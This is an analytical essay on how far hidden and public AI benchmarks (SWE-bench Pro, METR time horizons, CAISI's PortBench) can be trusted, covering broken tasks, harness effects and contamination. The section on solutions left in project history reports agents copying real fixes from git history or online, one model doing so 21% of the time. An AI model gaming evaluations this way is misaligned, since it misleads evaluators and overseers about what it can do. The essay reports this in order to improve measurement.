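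Comparing the two generations of models gives some evidence about contamination. The older models, which Scale AI used, were available on September 18, 2025, the day before it announced the benchmark, so none of them could have trained on the published tasks. Their log-odds dropped by 0.48 on average, compared with 0.41 for the four newer models, which could have trained on them. If training on the published tasks had helped the newer models a lot, their drop should have been larger. The errors are large enough to hide a moderate increase, and the harness changed between generations, but the simplest explanation is that most of the gap comes from differences in the software the tasks are drawn from. A general advantage from having seen open-source code would produce the same pattern, though, because both generations could have had it.

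This check is out of date for the strongest models. According to Morph, neither the commercial leaderboard nor Scale AI's public one has changed since July 9, 2026. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, solves 89.9% of the tasks, but the model is on neither leaderboard.

### What audits of the public tasks found

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026 after estimating that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. The estimate falls between the results of two reviews of the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged. OpenAI's AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither group looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so some of those may be broken too.

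The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Some task descriptions were also misleading about the correct behaviour.

An independent audit of 100 random public tasks, done with Claude's help in February, also found that lenient tests were the most common problem. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but the tests always supplied one. In another, an agent that followed the description correctly would fail, because the tests dated from when the project's "is not one of" operator was mistakenly a copy of "is one of", a bug the developers later fixed.

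These faults make the highest scores hard to interpret. If lenient tests are the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, the other tasks the engineers found broken make up 24.7%, and most of those should tend to reject good solutions. A model that failed all of that 24.7% and solved everything else would score 75.3%. According to OpenAI, the best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a fifth of the tasks that seemed unfair, and one scoring 89.9% must have passed more than half. Some of these passes could be good guesses from the conventions of the surrounding code, and others could come from having seen the original solution.

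#### What this implies for the hidden tasks

The held-out tasks came from the same process and the same kind of project, so the best guess is that about 30% of them, or some 260 tasks, are broken too. Comparing the two sets could still reveal overfitting, because if both have the same mix of faults, the faults will affect both scores by about the same amount.

It's harder to guess for the commercial tasks. OpenAI attributes many of the faults to how developers write open-source changes. They often settle the details in long discussions, and their tests check for one particular solution rather than every acceptable one. A small startup may settle even more details in conversation, leaving the people who write the task descriptions with less information. But the company that sold the code may have been able to answer questions about it.

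A modest difference in the share of faulty tasks could produce the whole gap between public and commercial scores. Suppose 25% of the public tasks reject all correct solutions. Muse Spark 1.1's score of 61.5% would then mean it solved 82% of the sound tasks. If it also solved 82% of the sound commercial tasks, and 37% of the commercial tasks were faulty, it would score about 51.5% on the commercial set. Its 10-point drop would then be no evidence that it is worse at working on private code. However, faults of this kind should reduce every model's score by the same proportion, and GPT-5.4 lost 27% of its score while Opus 4.6 lost 9%. This difference is about two standard errors without pairing, so faults alone are a possible but not especially good explanation.

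According to Morph, Scale AI released a second version of the public set on September 22, 2026, with 642 tasks, and reported that the reference solution passes in every one. This is a useful check on the environment, but it doesn't catch unfair tests, because the tests were written for the reference solution. The new version has 89 fewer tasks than the first, so at least 111 of the 200 tasks that OpenAI's agents had judged broken must remain, possibly after repairs.

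Comparing scores on the new public version with old commercial scores can also exaggerate the gap between them. Muse Spark 1.1 solved about 450 of the original 731 public tasks, or 61.5%. If it had failed all 89 of the tasks since removed, the same 450 solutions would score 70% on the remaining 642. Its gap to the old commercial score would grow from 10 points to more than 18. Anyone making this comparison needs to know whether Scale AI has cleaned up the commercial tasks in the same way.

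### What reruns reveal about the harness

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit unrelated to the US government's CAISI, reran several models on the 731 public tasks. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares results from Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line, with the developers' own figures. For OpenAI's models, CAIS also used Codex, the company's coding harness.

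| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (xhigh) | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano (xhigh) | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not run | 51.6% |

OpenAI's models evidently do better in Codex, the harness OpenAI built. All three came within 4 points of OpenAI's figures in Codex but fell 7 to 16 points short in Terminus-2. Opus 4.6 beat Anthropic's figure in Terminus-2.

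On the public tasks, GPT-5.4 led Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points in Scale AI's runs but trailed it by 6.2 points in CAIS's Terminus-2 runs. The gap changed by 13.4 points even though the tasks were the same and both harnesses relied on the command line. It changed by less, 10.9 points, between the public and commercial tasks in a single harness. The two organizations may have used different settings for Opus, so the harness may not explain the whole 13.4-point change. Still, an outsider who compared a custodian's hidden scores with public scores from another source could easily mistake a change like this for a sign of contamination.

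#### Solutions left in the project's history

During its first large runs, CAIS found that agents could sometimes copy the answer. Each agent's copy of the project still contained a record of later changes, including the real fix, and agents could also look up the repaired project online. CAIS removed the later history and blocked access to GitHub, but it warns that stronger models may find other ways around the test. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from project histories.

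The effect on scores could be large. Morph describes a user's test of 100 public tasks in which Opus 4.6, running in mini-swe-agent, exploited the history 21% of the time. The harness's maintainers closed the problem report in March 2026, but Scale AI hasn't said whether its leaderboard runs used a corrected version. Opus 4.6 scored 4.8 points higher in CAIS's runs than on Scale AI's leaderboard, but copying doesn't seem to explain the difference, since CAIS had closed off the history.

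An agent can copy the answer to a private task if the answer comes with the task. Scale AI built the commercial tasks, like the public ones, from consecutive versions of each project, so the commercial tasks' histories may also have been exposed. If so, copying would have raised both scores, and a small drop from public to commercial, like Opus 4.6's, would not show that the model can work on unfamiliar code. If only the public tasks exposed their histories, copying would make the drop look too large. According to Morph, the new public version keeps agents offline and grades their work in a fresh environment, but this doesn't show how the earlier commercial runs were set up.

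Other harness problems make scores too low because they can cause good repairs to be marked as failures. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, from the coding-agent company Cognition, lists missing software dependencies, inconsistent time limits, errors in collecting an agent's changes, and graders that ran out of memory. Outside users found these problems by running the public tasks, which they can't do with the 1,134 hidden ones.

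## Rankings and trends across different hidden and public suites

Suites from unrelated organizations have much less in common than the parts of SWE-bench Pro, so agreement between them is better evidence that they measure a real ability. Disagreement is harder to interpret because the tasks, harnesses and scoring rules all differ. Few models have results on any given pair of suites, so researchers often compare trends over time instead. The best-known trend comes from METR's suite, which is mostly private.

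### How METR computes a time horizon

METR measures time horizons in human working time, so it pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to attempt most of the tasks and times them. They usually get the same instructions and tools as an agent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) draws on 2,529 hours of these attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if two people repair the library's fines in 40 and 90 minutes, the task's length is one hour.

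Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For each model it fits the curve

success probability = σ( β(log₂ h − log₂ t) )

where t is the task's length, and h and β are chosen to match the model's results. This is close to the two-parameter IRT model, except that difficulty comes from human working time instead of from the results of AI models. When t equals h the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β says how fast success falls off as tasks get longer, and on METR's original suite it averaged about 0.6. With that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon solves 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon.

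According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which is not how long the agent itself works. Among tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always solves roughly a third, never solves another third, and sometimes solves the rest, so it doesn't have a 50% chance on every one. Another suite's two-hour tasks could easily include more of the kind that GPT-5 never solves.

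The people whom METR times are also new to the code. When Kwa and colleagues timed work on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A task that METR measures at two hours might therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

Converting scores to horizons makes them easier to picture but adds little to a ranking. METR found that its curves predicted unseen tasks best when every model had the same slope. With a shared slope, the model with the higher weighted average score always has the longer horizon, provided the models attempted the same tasks. *How to game the METR plot* similarly finds that plain accuracy on HCAST, the largest part of the suite, predicts the trend in horizons.

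### The private tasks and the public ones

Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the suite that METR introduced in early 2026, has 228 tasks, of which 34 are public. The public tasks include 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. The remaining public task is one of 66 very short tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script.

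METR recalculated each model's horizon without the public tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, some up and some down. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of this came from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did far better than the previous version of the model:

| Public RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
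|---|---|---|
| Train a chat model | 0% | 100% |
| Coding-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling-law study | 25% | 86% |
| Repair an embedding | 50% | 100% |

Training on the public tasks could produce this pattern. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorized them. METR attributes the pattern to Opus 4.6 being unusually good at optimization problems like those in RE-Bench. But there are no private RE-Bench tasks to compare with, so the horizons alone can't show which explanation is right. They do show how much a few long tasks can affect the result. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for leading models at the time, and argued that solving one or two more would lengthen a model's horizon considerably.

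### Running out of long tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks. METR enlarged it for version 1.1, but in a February 2026 progress report, METR described even the new version as nearly saturated. None of its tasks is longer than 30 hours.

Estimates near that limit can behave oddly. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though better results should lengthen it. In the real data, occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it took longer to fall to 50%, and the suite had few very long tasks to bring it down sooner. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve, and its intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. When METR added an early version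 of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR published a new version of the chart in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow tenfold in a year.

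Longer tasks let a suite measure more capable agents, but paying several people to spend weeks on each task is expensive. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that even in version 1.1, 29% of the tasks had no valid human times and relied on an expert's estimate. METR calculates that one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. If the new suite relies more on estimates, a horizon of a week could be much less certain than the older horizons of an hour or two.

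The November update also included tasks that depend on judgement, on which METR got very different results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A long time horizon on tasks that a program can check is therefore poor evidence about work that needs an expert to assess it.

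### Trends on METR's tasks and on public benchmarks

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the longest time horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days.

Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come with engineers' estimates of how long each fix should take. For models released in 2024, horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and every 104 days on METR's tasks. They found that progress looked faster on the public benchmark because the engineers had underestimated how long the easiest fixes take, though contamination could also produce such a gap.

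Suppose a weak model's true horizon is 15 minutes and a strong model's is an hour, a fourfold increase, or two doublings. If the engineers labelled the 15-minute tasks as 5-minute ones but got the hour-long tasks right, the increase would look twelvefold, or 3.6 doublings. The estimated doubling time would then be 44% too short, even though no tasks had leaked.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to nine existing benchmarks. On programming, science questions and contest mathematics, the best models had horizons of roughly one to three hours, which doubled every two to six months. On tasks done by operating a computer through its screen or web pages, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. Progress wasn't clearly slower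 than exponential in any of these fields.

Most of these estimates are rough. Many benchmarks publish only a model's average score, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and calculated the time horizon that would produce that average. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut came within a factor of two of the full method. The estimates of how long tasks take humans were often less reliable than METR's usual ones. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the analyst assumed 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on his own practice for job interviews. Time horizons made no sense for video benchmarks, because questions about long videos were barely harder than questions about short ones.

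METR also warns that researchers may tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. If so, the nine benchmarks would make fast progress look more widespread than it is.

### Why equal doubling times are weak evidence

We'd expect scores on two suites to rise together whether or not they measure the same skill, because different AI skills can improve together as developers add computing power, data and training. Similarly, children's heights and vocabularies both increase as they grow up, though measuring height doesn't test vocabulary.

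Time horizons can double at the same rate in two fields and still differ greatly in length. METR put computer use about two years behind the other fields. If horizons double every four months, two years is six doublings, a 64-fold difference in the length of task a model can handle.

They are also compatible with opposite rankings. Here are invented horizons for two developers on two suites:

| Model | Suite X | Suite Y |
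|---|---|---|
| North, January | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| South, January | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| North, May | 120 minutes | 10 minutes |
| South, May | 60 minutes | 20 minutes |

The longest horizon doubles in four months on both suites, X and Y. But North leads on X and South leads on Y in both January and May, so someone choosing a model would learn almost nothing from the matching trends.

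Doubling times are also insensitive to some large errors. If METR's human times were all three times too long, every horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would still be correct. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. This makes doubling times useful for measuring how fast models are improving on METR's tasks, but matching another suite's doubling time doesn't confirm METR's horizons. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR found stronger people for its harder tasks, which would change the trend.

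Even on one suite, each doubling of the time horizon doesn't represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, though difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If another suite had no range where difficulty barely rose, models could have a different doubling time on it even if it measured the same ability.

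A difference in doubling times could in principle reveal contamination, but only if the advantage from contamination grew over time. If every model gained the same amount from leaked tasks, the public horizons would all be too long, but the trend would look normal. To detect a growing advantage, an analyst would also need human times measured in the same way on both suites, which METR didn't have for SWE-bench Verified.

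### One large factor and a smaller agentic one

Public benchmarks rank models fairly similarly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 of them. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This suggests that much of what any benchmark measures is general ability, though including models from different years inflates the correlations. Epoch AI gives METR's time horizons as an example of a measure that has high correlations even though current models differ on it.

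Time horizons also track the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues compared horizons with their own combined estimates of capability and with individual benchmarks. Individual benchmarks typically explained 62% of the variation in horizons, less than the combined estimates did, but none had more than 13 models in common with METR. With 13 models, the correlation of 0.79 implied by that 62% has a 95% interval of about 0.42 to 0.93.

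A close fit between the two measures is less significant than it seems, because any two measures that rise in a straight line over time will be strongly correlated. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability rises this way, and so does the logarithm of METR's horizons. Both measures also show progress speeding up in 2024. Models may really have begun to improve faster, or developers may have begun to train more heavily on the kind of checkable task that makes up most benchmarks.

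Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to benchmark scores to find out whether they reflect more than one ability. This method finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that explains the most variation between models, then a second, uncorrelated combination that explains the most of what remains. The first component was large, and models with a high value on it did well on nearly everything. The second was much smaller and only borderline significant compared with components from random data. Models with a high value on it were good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and apparently at mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

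A small second factor can matter a lot when the models are close competitors. Let g be a model's general ability and c its agentic leaning, and suppose that the two are unrelated. An agent suite measures g + c, a vision benchmark measures g − c, and neither has any error. If V(g) and V(c) are the variances of the two factors across the models being compared, the correlation between the suites is

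( V(g) − V(c) ) / ( V(g) + V(c) ).

Across several generations of models, the standard deviation of g might be five times that of c. The correlation is then 24/26, or 0.92, and the second factor looks negligible. Among the leading models of one season, g might vary no more than c does, and the correlation is then zero even though the suites haven't changed. So a hidden agent suite and a public vision benchmark can rank the leading models differently without anything being wrong with either.

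### Private suites run by AI companies

Companies that build or sell AI also rank models on their own tasks. Their suites may resemble customers' work more closely than a public benchmark does, but the companies have a stake in the results. Cursor, for example, sells a coding tool that offers other developers' models alongside its own, and it has a private suite called CursorBench. Cursor has good reason to pick tasks its customers care about, but it also benefits if its own model does well.

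According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic has an internal version of the index that covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic links it to Epoch AI's public data through a small set of shared results. Anthropic can use the internal version to see whether its models are improving faster than before. Outsiders will have more trouble comparing its scores with the public index, because a link based on few shared results may be inaccurate.

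Anthropic could have reasons to want either high or low scores. High scores help sell models and shares, but a company whose safety policy imposes extra duties above some level of capability may prefer a low score. Readers can make some allowance for this. If a company's private suite ranks a model higher than public benchmarks do, the result is more credible when the model is a competitor's than when it is the company's own.

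OpenAI and Google have also released figures on how their models handle internal research work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, for the same models, METR-style time horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that benchmarks and forecasts based on them greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. The internal figures deserve some weight because neither company has an obvious commercial reason to make its models look weak.

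The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Naam estimated most of the benchmark horizons from scores on the Epoch index because METR hadn't measured them. The two sides may also be based on different people's time. If OpenAI's task lengths describe employees who already know the code, a 33-fold gap could shrink to between twofold and sevenfold, because METR found that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Some tasks that employees give to AI may also be impossible, whereas METR checked that people could do the tasks in its original suite.

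### Comparing only the leading models

Kwa and colleagues report that the errors in different models' time horizons are highly correlated, so pairing should help here as it does with plain scores. METR calculates each model's interval separately, but it could repeatedly resample its tasks and record how often one model beats the other on the same sample. This wouldn't help much with models near the ceiling of version 1.1, because there are too few tasks at that level to distinguish them.

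The best public benchmark to compare with METR's ranking is another agentic one with long software tasks, because it should depend on a similar mix of general and agentic ability. Even then, the choice of harness can change the order of models, as it seems to have done on SWE-bench Pro. METR chooses a harness for each model after trying candidates on a separate set of tasks, and some candidates, such as Claude Code and Codex, come from the models' own developers.

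When too few models come from the same few months, an analyst can include somewhat older ones and remove the trend over time. The analyst calculates how far each model's result is above or below the trend for its release date, on both the hidden suite and the public benchmark. If the models that beat the trend on one also beat it on the other, the suites agree for some reason besides newer models scoring higher on both. Replacing release dates with scores on the Epoch index would test for a shared ability beyond general capability, provided that neither suite contributes to the index. With ten models, the correlation between the two sets of deviations would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so this test can detect only strong agreement.

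## Government institutes and developers' reported scores

METR, Scale AI and Cursor each use their own tasks and harness, so both vary when their results are compared. A government institute can avoid this by running public and hidden suites on the same models in one harness. In May 2026, CAISI published such a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. CAISI found the model about eight months behind the leading American models, compared with about two months according to DeepSeek's own figures.

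### Where the eight months come from

On CAISI's rating scale, each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 has a rating of 1260, Claude Opus 4.6 has 999, V4 has 800 and GPT-5.4 mini has 749. For a task that V4 solves half the time, these ratings imply a 93% chance of success for GPT-5.5, 76% for Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT-5.4 mini.

V4's rating is close to that of GPT-5, which was eight months old at the time. DeepSeek reported scores that put V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. Opus 4.6 is rated 199 points above V4, so the two assessments differ by roughly a factor of three in the odds of solving a task. The 95% margins on both ratings are under 30 points, so the difference is too large to be due to chance in the results. It depends much more on which benchmarks go into the comparison.

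V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's table, all four of them in science or mathematics. It was one point behind on GPQA-Diamond's science questions and five points behind on SWE-bench Verified. It was 14 to 17 points behind on PortBench, the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, and a set of hacking puzzles called CTF-Archive-Diamond. DeepSeek's technical report featured none of those three. Someone who looked only at the other six benchmarks could honestly conclude that V4 had nearly caught up with Opus 4.6.

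### How PortBench works

In each PortBench task, the agent gets a working command-line tool and has to rewrite it in another programming language. For example, it might have to rewrite a Python program that counts the words in a file in Rust. The grader then runs the new version on hidden test cases, such as an empty file or a file with accented letters. A port that passes 18 of 20 cases scores 90%. Many tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only a line or two changed in an existing Python project, so the two suites test rather different kinds of programming.

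CAISI said in May that it would publish a detailed description of PortBench. Its reports so far describe the benchmark only briefly and omit the number of tasks, but the reported standard errors can be used to estimate an upper limit. In CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2, V4's PortBench score is 43.8% with a standard error of 5.4 points. Task scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.438 can't have a variance above 0.438 × 0.562, or 0.246. Dividing 0.246 by 0.054² gives 84. If CAISI calculated the error from the spread between tasks, V4's score comes from at most about 85 tasks, and probably fewer, because partial credit usually reduces the spread. With errors of this size, V4's 34-point gap to GPT-5.5 is far too large to be chance. Its 16-point gap to Opus 4.6 is only about two and a half standard errors.

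### The checks CAISI made

CAISI ran V4 on its own rented servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. This rules out a damaged copy of the model or a badly wrong setting. It is a weaker check on the agent benchmarks, because GPQA-Diamond's multiple-choice questions need no tools. A harness that garbled the results of V4's commands would have lowered V4's PortBench score without affecting its GPQA-Diamond score. Reproducing one of DeepSeek's agent scores would have been a better test.

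CAISI also fixed its suite of benchmarks before seeing the results, whereas a developer can report only the benchmarks that suit its model. Outsiders cannot verify that CAISI did so, though, and CAISI was more selective when it presented the results. One chart shows DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside benchmarks from CAISI's suite "on which DeepSeek V4 lags", but the eight-month estimate uses the whole suite.

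CAISI gave every model the same harness and token budget on a given benchmark. For PortBench the budget was a million weighted tokens. CAISI counts tokens the model writes at full weight, distinct tokens it reads at 23%, and all tokens it reads, including repeats, at 2%. Repeats add up because an agent rereads its growing transcript on every turn. An agent that writes 300,000 tokens and reads 400,000 distinct ones, or 25 million including repeats, has used 300,000 + 92,000 + 500,000 = 892,000 of its million. A model that reasons at length before each command gets fewer turns under this rule, so a common budget can hurt some models more than others. V4 ran at its maximum reasoning effort, and CAISI's reports don't give the share of attempts that ran out of budget.

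### Was V4 tuned to public tests?

The obvious explanation for V4's results is that DeepSeek trained it on public benchmarks or on tasks very like them. If so, V4 should lose more between a public suite and a hidden one than other models with similar public scores. CAISI's two software suites allow a rough test:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (hidden) | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
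|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 | 0.18 |
| Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 30 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 | 1.36 |

V4 lost 30 points, while GPT-5.5 lost only 3. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model with almost the same public score as V4, lost 32, so anyone who treats V4's drop as a sign of tuning has to treat GPT-5.4 mini's drop the same way.

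PortBench may simply separate models that have similar scores on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Verified is nearly saturated, and all four models score within 8 points of each other on it, compared with a range of 37 points on PortBench. A straight line through the scores of OpenAI's two models predicts a PortBench score of 46% for DeepSeek's V4, which got 44%, and 69% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which got 60%. Opus 4.6 is therefore further below the line than V4.

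This test is too imprecise to clear V4 completely. If GPT-5.4 mini's scores have errors similar to V4's, the 2-point difference between their drops has a standard error of about 8.5 points. V4's true drop could be anywhere from 19 points smaller to 15 points larger than GPT-5.4 mini's. OpenAI may also have tuned GPT-5.4 mini to public tests, and comparing the two models can't reveal tuning they share.

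#### An American model with a larger drop

The July report adds three models:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (hidden) | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% | 9.5 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% | 26.4 | 1.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% | 33.6 | 1.45 |

Opus 4.8 has the largest drop in log-odds of all seven models. It leads GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public suite and trails it by 17 on the hidden one. That 23-point swing is more than four standard errors, even without pairing, so it's very unlikely to be due to chance.

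Saturation can't explain it either, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 swap ranks. Opus 4.8 may be better at repairing Python projects than at writing programs in other languages, or the harness or token budget may have limited it on the longer tasks. Anthropic may also have trained it on something close to SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.8 scored 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the public suite and less than a point higher on PortBench, but this is only weak evidence because each PortBench score has an error of around 4 points.

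The American models' scores drop by 0.18 to 1.48 in log-odds from SWE-bench Verified to PortBench. The drops for V4 and GLM-5.2 are within that range, so a large drop isn't unique to Chinese models.

#### A public benchmark with the same gap

CTF-Archive-Diamond gives another way to test the tuning explanation, because it is public. V4 trails Opus 4.6 there by 0.59 in log-odds, compared with 0.65 on PortBench and 0.69 on the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2. Hiding the tasks made almost no difference. (V4's hacking score is less certain than the others, because CAISI tested it on only some of the tasks and estimated the rest with IRT.)

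The developer may have aimed its training at well-known benchmarks or reported the ones where its model does well. Either would explain these results better than memorization of published answers, though memorization could still have added some points to V4's public scores.

#### What partial credit does to log-odds

The log-odds figures for PortBench should be read with some caution, because PortBench scores average the share of test cases that each port passes. A score of 74% on SWE-bench Verified means that the model solved 74% of the tasks, so its odds of solving one are about 3 to 1. A PortBench score of 44% can't be converted to odds of success in the same way. It could come from an agent whose ports are perfect 44% of the time and pass no test cases otherwise, or from an agent whose every port passes 44% of the test cases. If only perfect ports counted, the first agent would still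 score 44% and the second would score zero.

(CAISI's July appendix describes partial credit for SWE-bench Verified as well. But the standard errors it gives for most models are what pass-or-fail marking of 489 tasks would produce.)

Partial credit has little effect on the comparison of V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, since their scores are close on both suites and comparing them in points leads to the same conclusion. It matters more for the comparison with GPT-5.5, because a pass-or-fail rule would make V4 look much worse if many of its ports are nearly right. CAISI could settle this by publishing the share of ports that pass every test case, without revealing anything about the tasks.

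### The objection that only one government can run the tests

On the forum Hacker News, ollin thought V4 was probably tuned to public benchmarks, but also offered a less charitable reading, that American models do best on "benchmarks that only the US government can run". A tester can unintentionally bias the results by fixing bugs that hurt some models while overlooking bugs that hurt others. ollin wouldn't be surprised if a Chinese-led evaluation reached the opposite conclusion.

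CAISI doesn't respond to critics by name, but its reports contain several partial answers. CAISI describes CTF-Archive-Diamond as public, although ollin counted it among the private benchmarks. The semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2 belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, which is not part of the government. PortBench is the only one of the three decisive benchmarks that outsiders can neither run nor ask someone else to run.

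PortBench also probably had less influence on the rating than ARC-AGI-2. CAISI weights domains equally, so PortBench had at most a tenth of the total weight, while ARC-AGI-2 had a fifth if it was the only test of abstract reasoning in the fit. CAISI could show how much PortBench matters by publishing the lag with and without it.

CAISI also made some choices that helped the Chinese models. For the mathematics benchmarks, it used a prompt from Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. CAISI also found that V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, V4's cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

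The way CAISI runs the models raises another fairness concern. CAISI runs Chinese open-weight models on its own servers, so their developers never see a PortBench task, but it uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. CAISI calls PortBench uncontaminated, and there's no evidence of a leak, but if tasks leaked this way, only the American developers could benefit. A custodian that wants to convince sceptics abroad would have to explain what data those cloud services keep.

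None of this lets an outsider find a bug in PortBench. The most persuasive reply to the objection is a public benchmark on which Chinese models are just as far behind, because a laboratory in Beijing could rerun it. CTF-Archive-Diamond is one such benchmark, and CAISI's later work on Kimi K3 provided another.

### CAISI's other reports on Chinese models

NIST published CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, in September 2025. The report covered models up to V3.1 and found that they lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Two months later, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to be the most capable Chinese model at its release. By the time CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's V4, its finding on cost had reversed, so its conclusions can change in favor of Chinese models on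 some questions.

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and CAISI rated it about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. The estimated lag had fallen from eight months to six, but this doesn't reliably show that Chinese developers are catching up, because CAISI had also changed its suite. The new suite had 15 benchmarks instead of 16 and left out ARC-AGI-2. V4 had done badly on that benchmark, so leaving it out may have made the lag look shorter.

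Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI replied that on the hidden benchmark PortBench it was significantly below even the older Opus 4.6, at 41.7% against 60%. CAISI's own runs of a public benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, also count against the claim. GLM-5.2 solved 75.3% of the tasks, compared with 79% for Opus 4.6 and 87.1% for Opus 4.8. At least part of the disagreement therefore comes from how the two sides ran their tests or which tests they chose. CAISI says that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, harnesses and token budgets.

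#### Kimi K3 on a public benchmark and a private one

In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) combines a public benchmark with a private one. The public one, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. The private one, The Last Ones, is a simulated computer network (a cyber range) that the model has to break into. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

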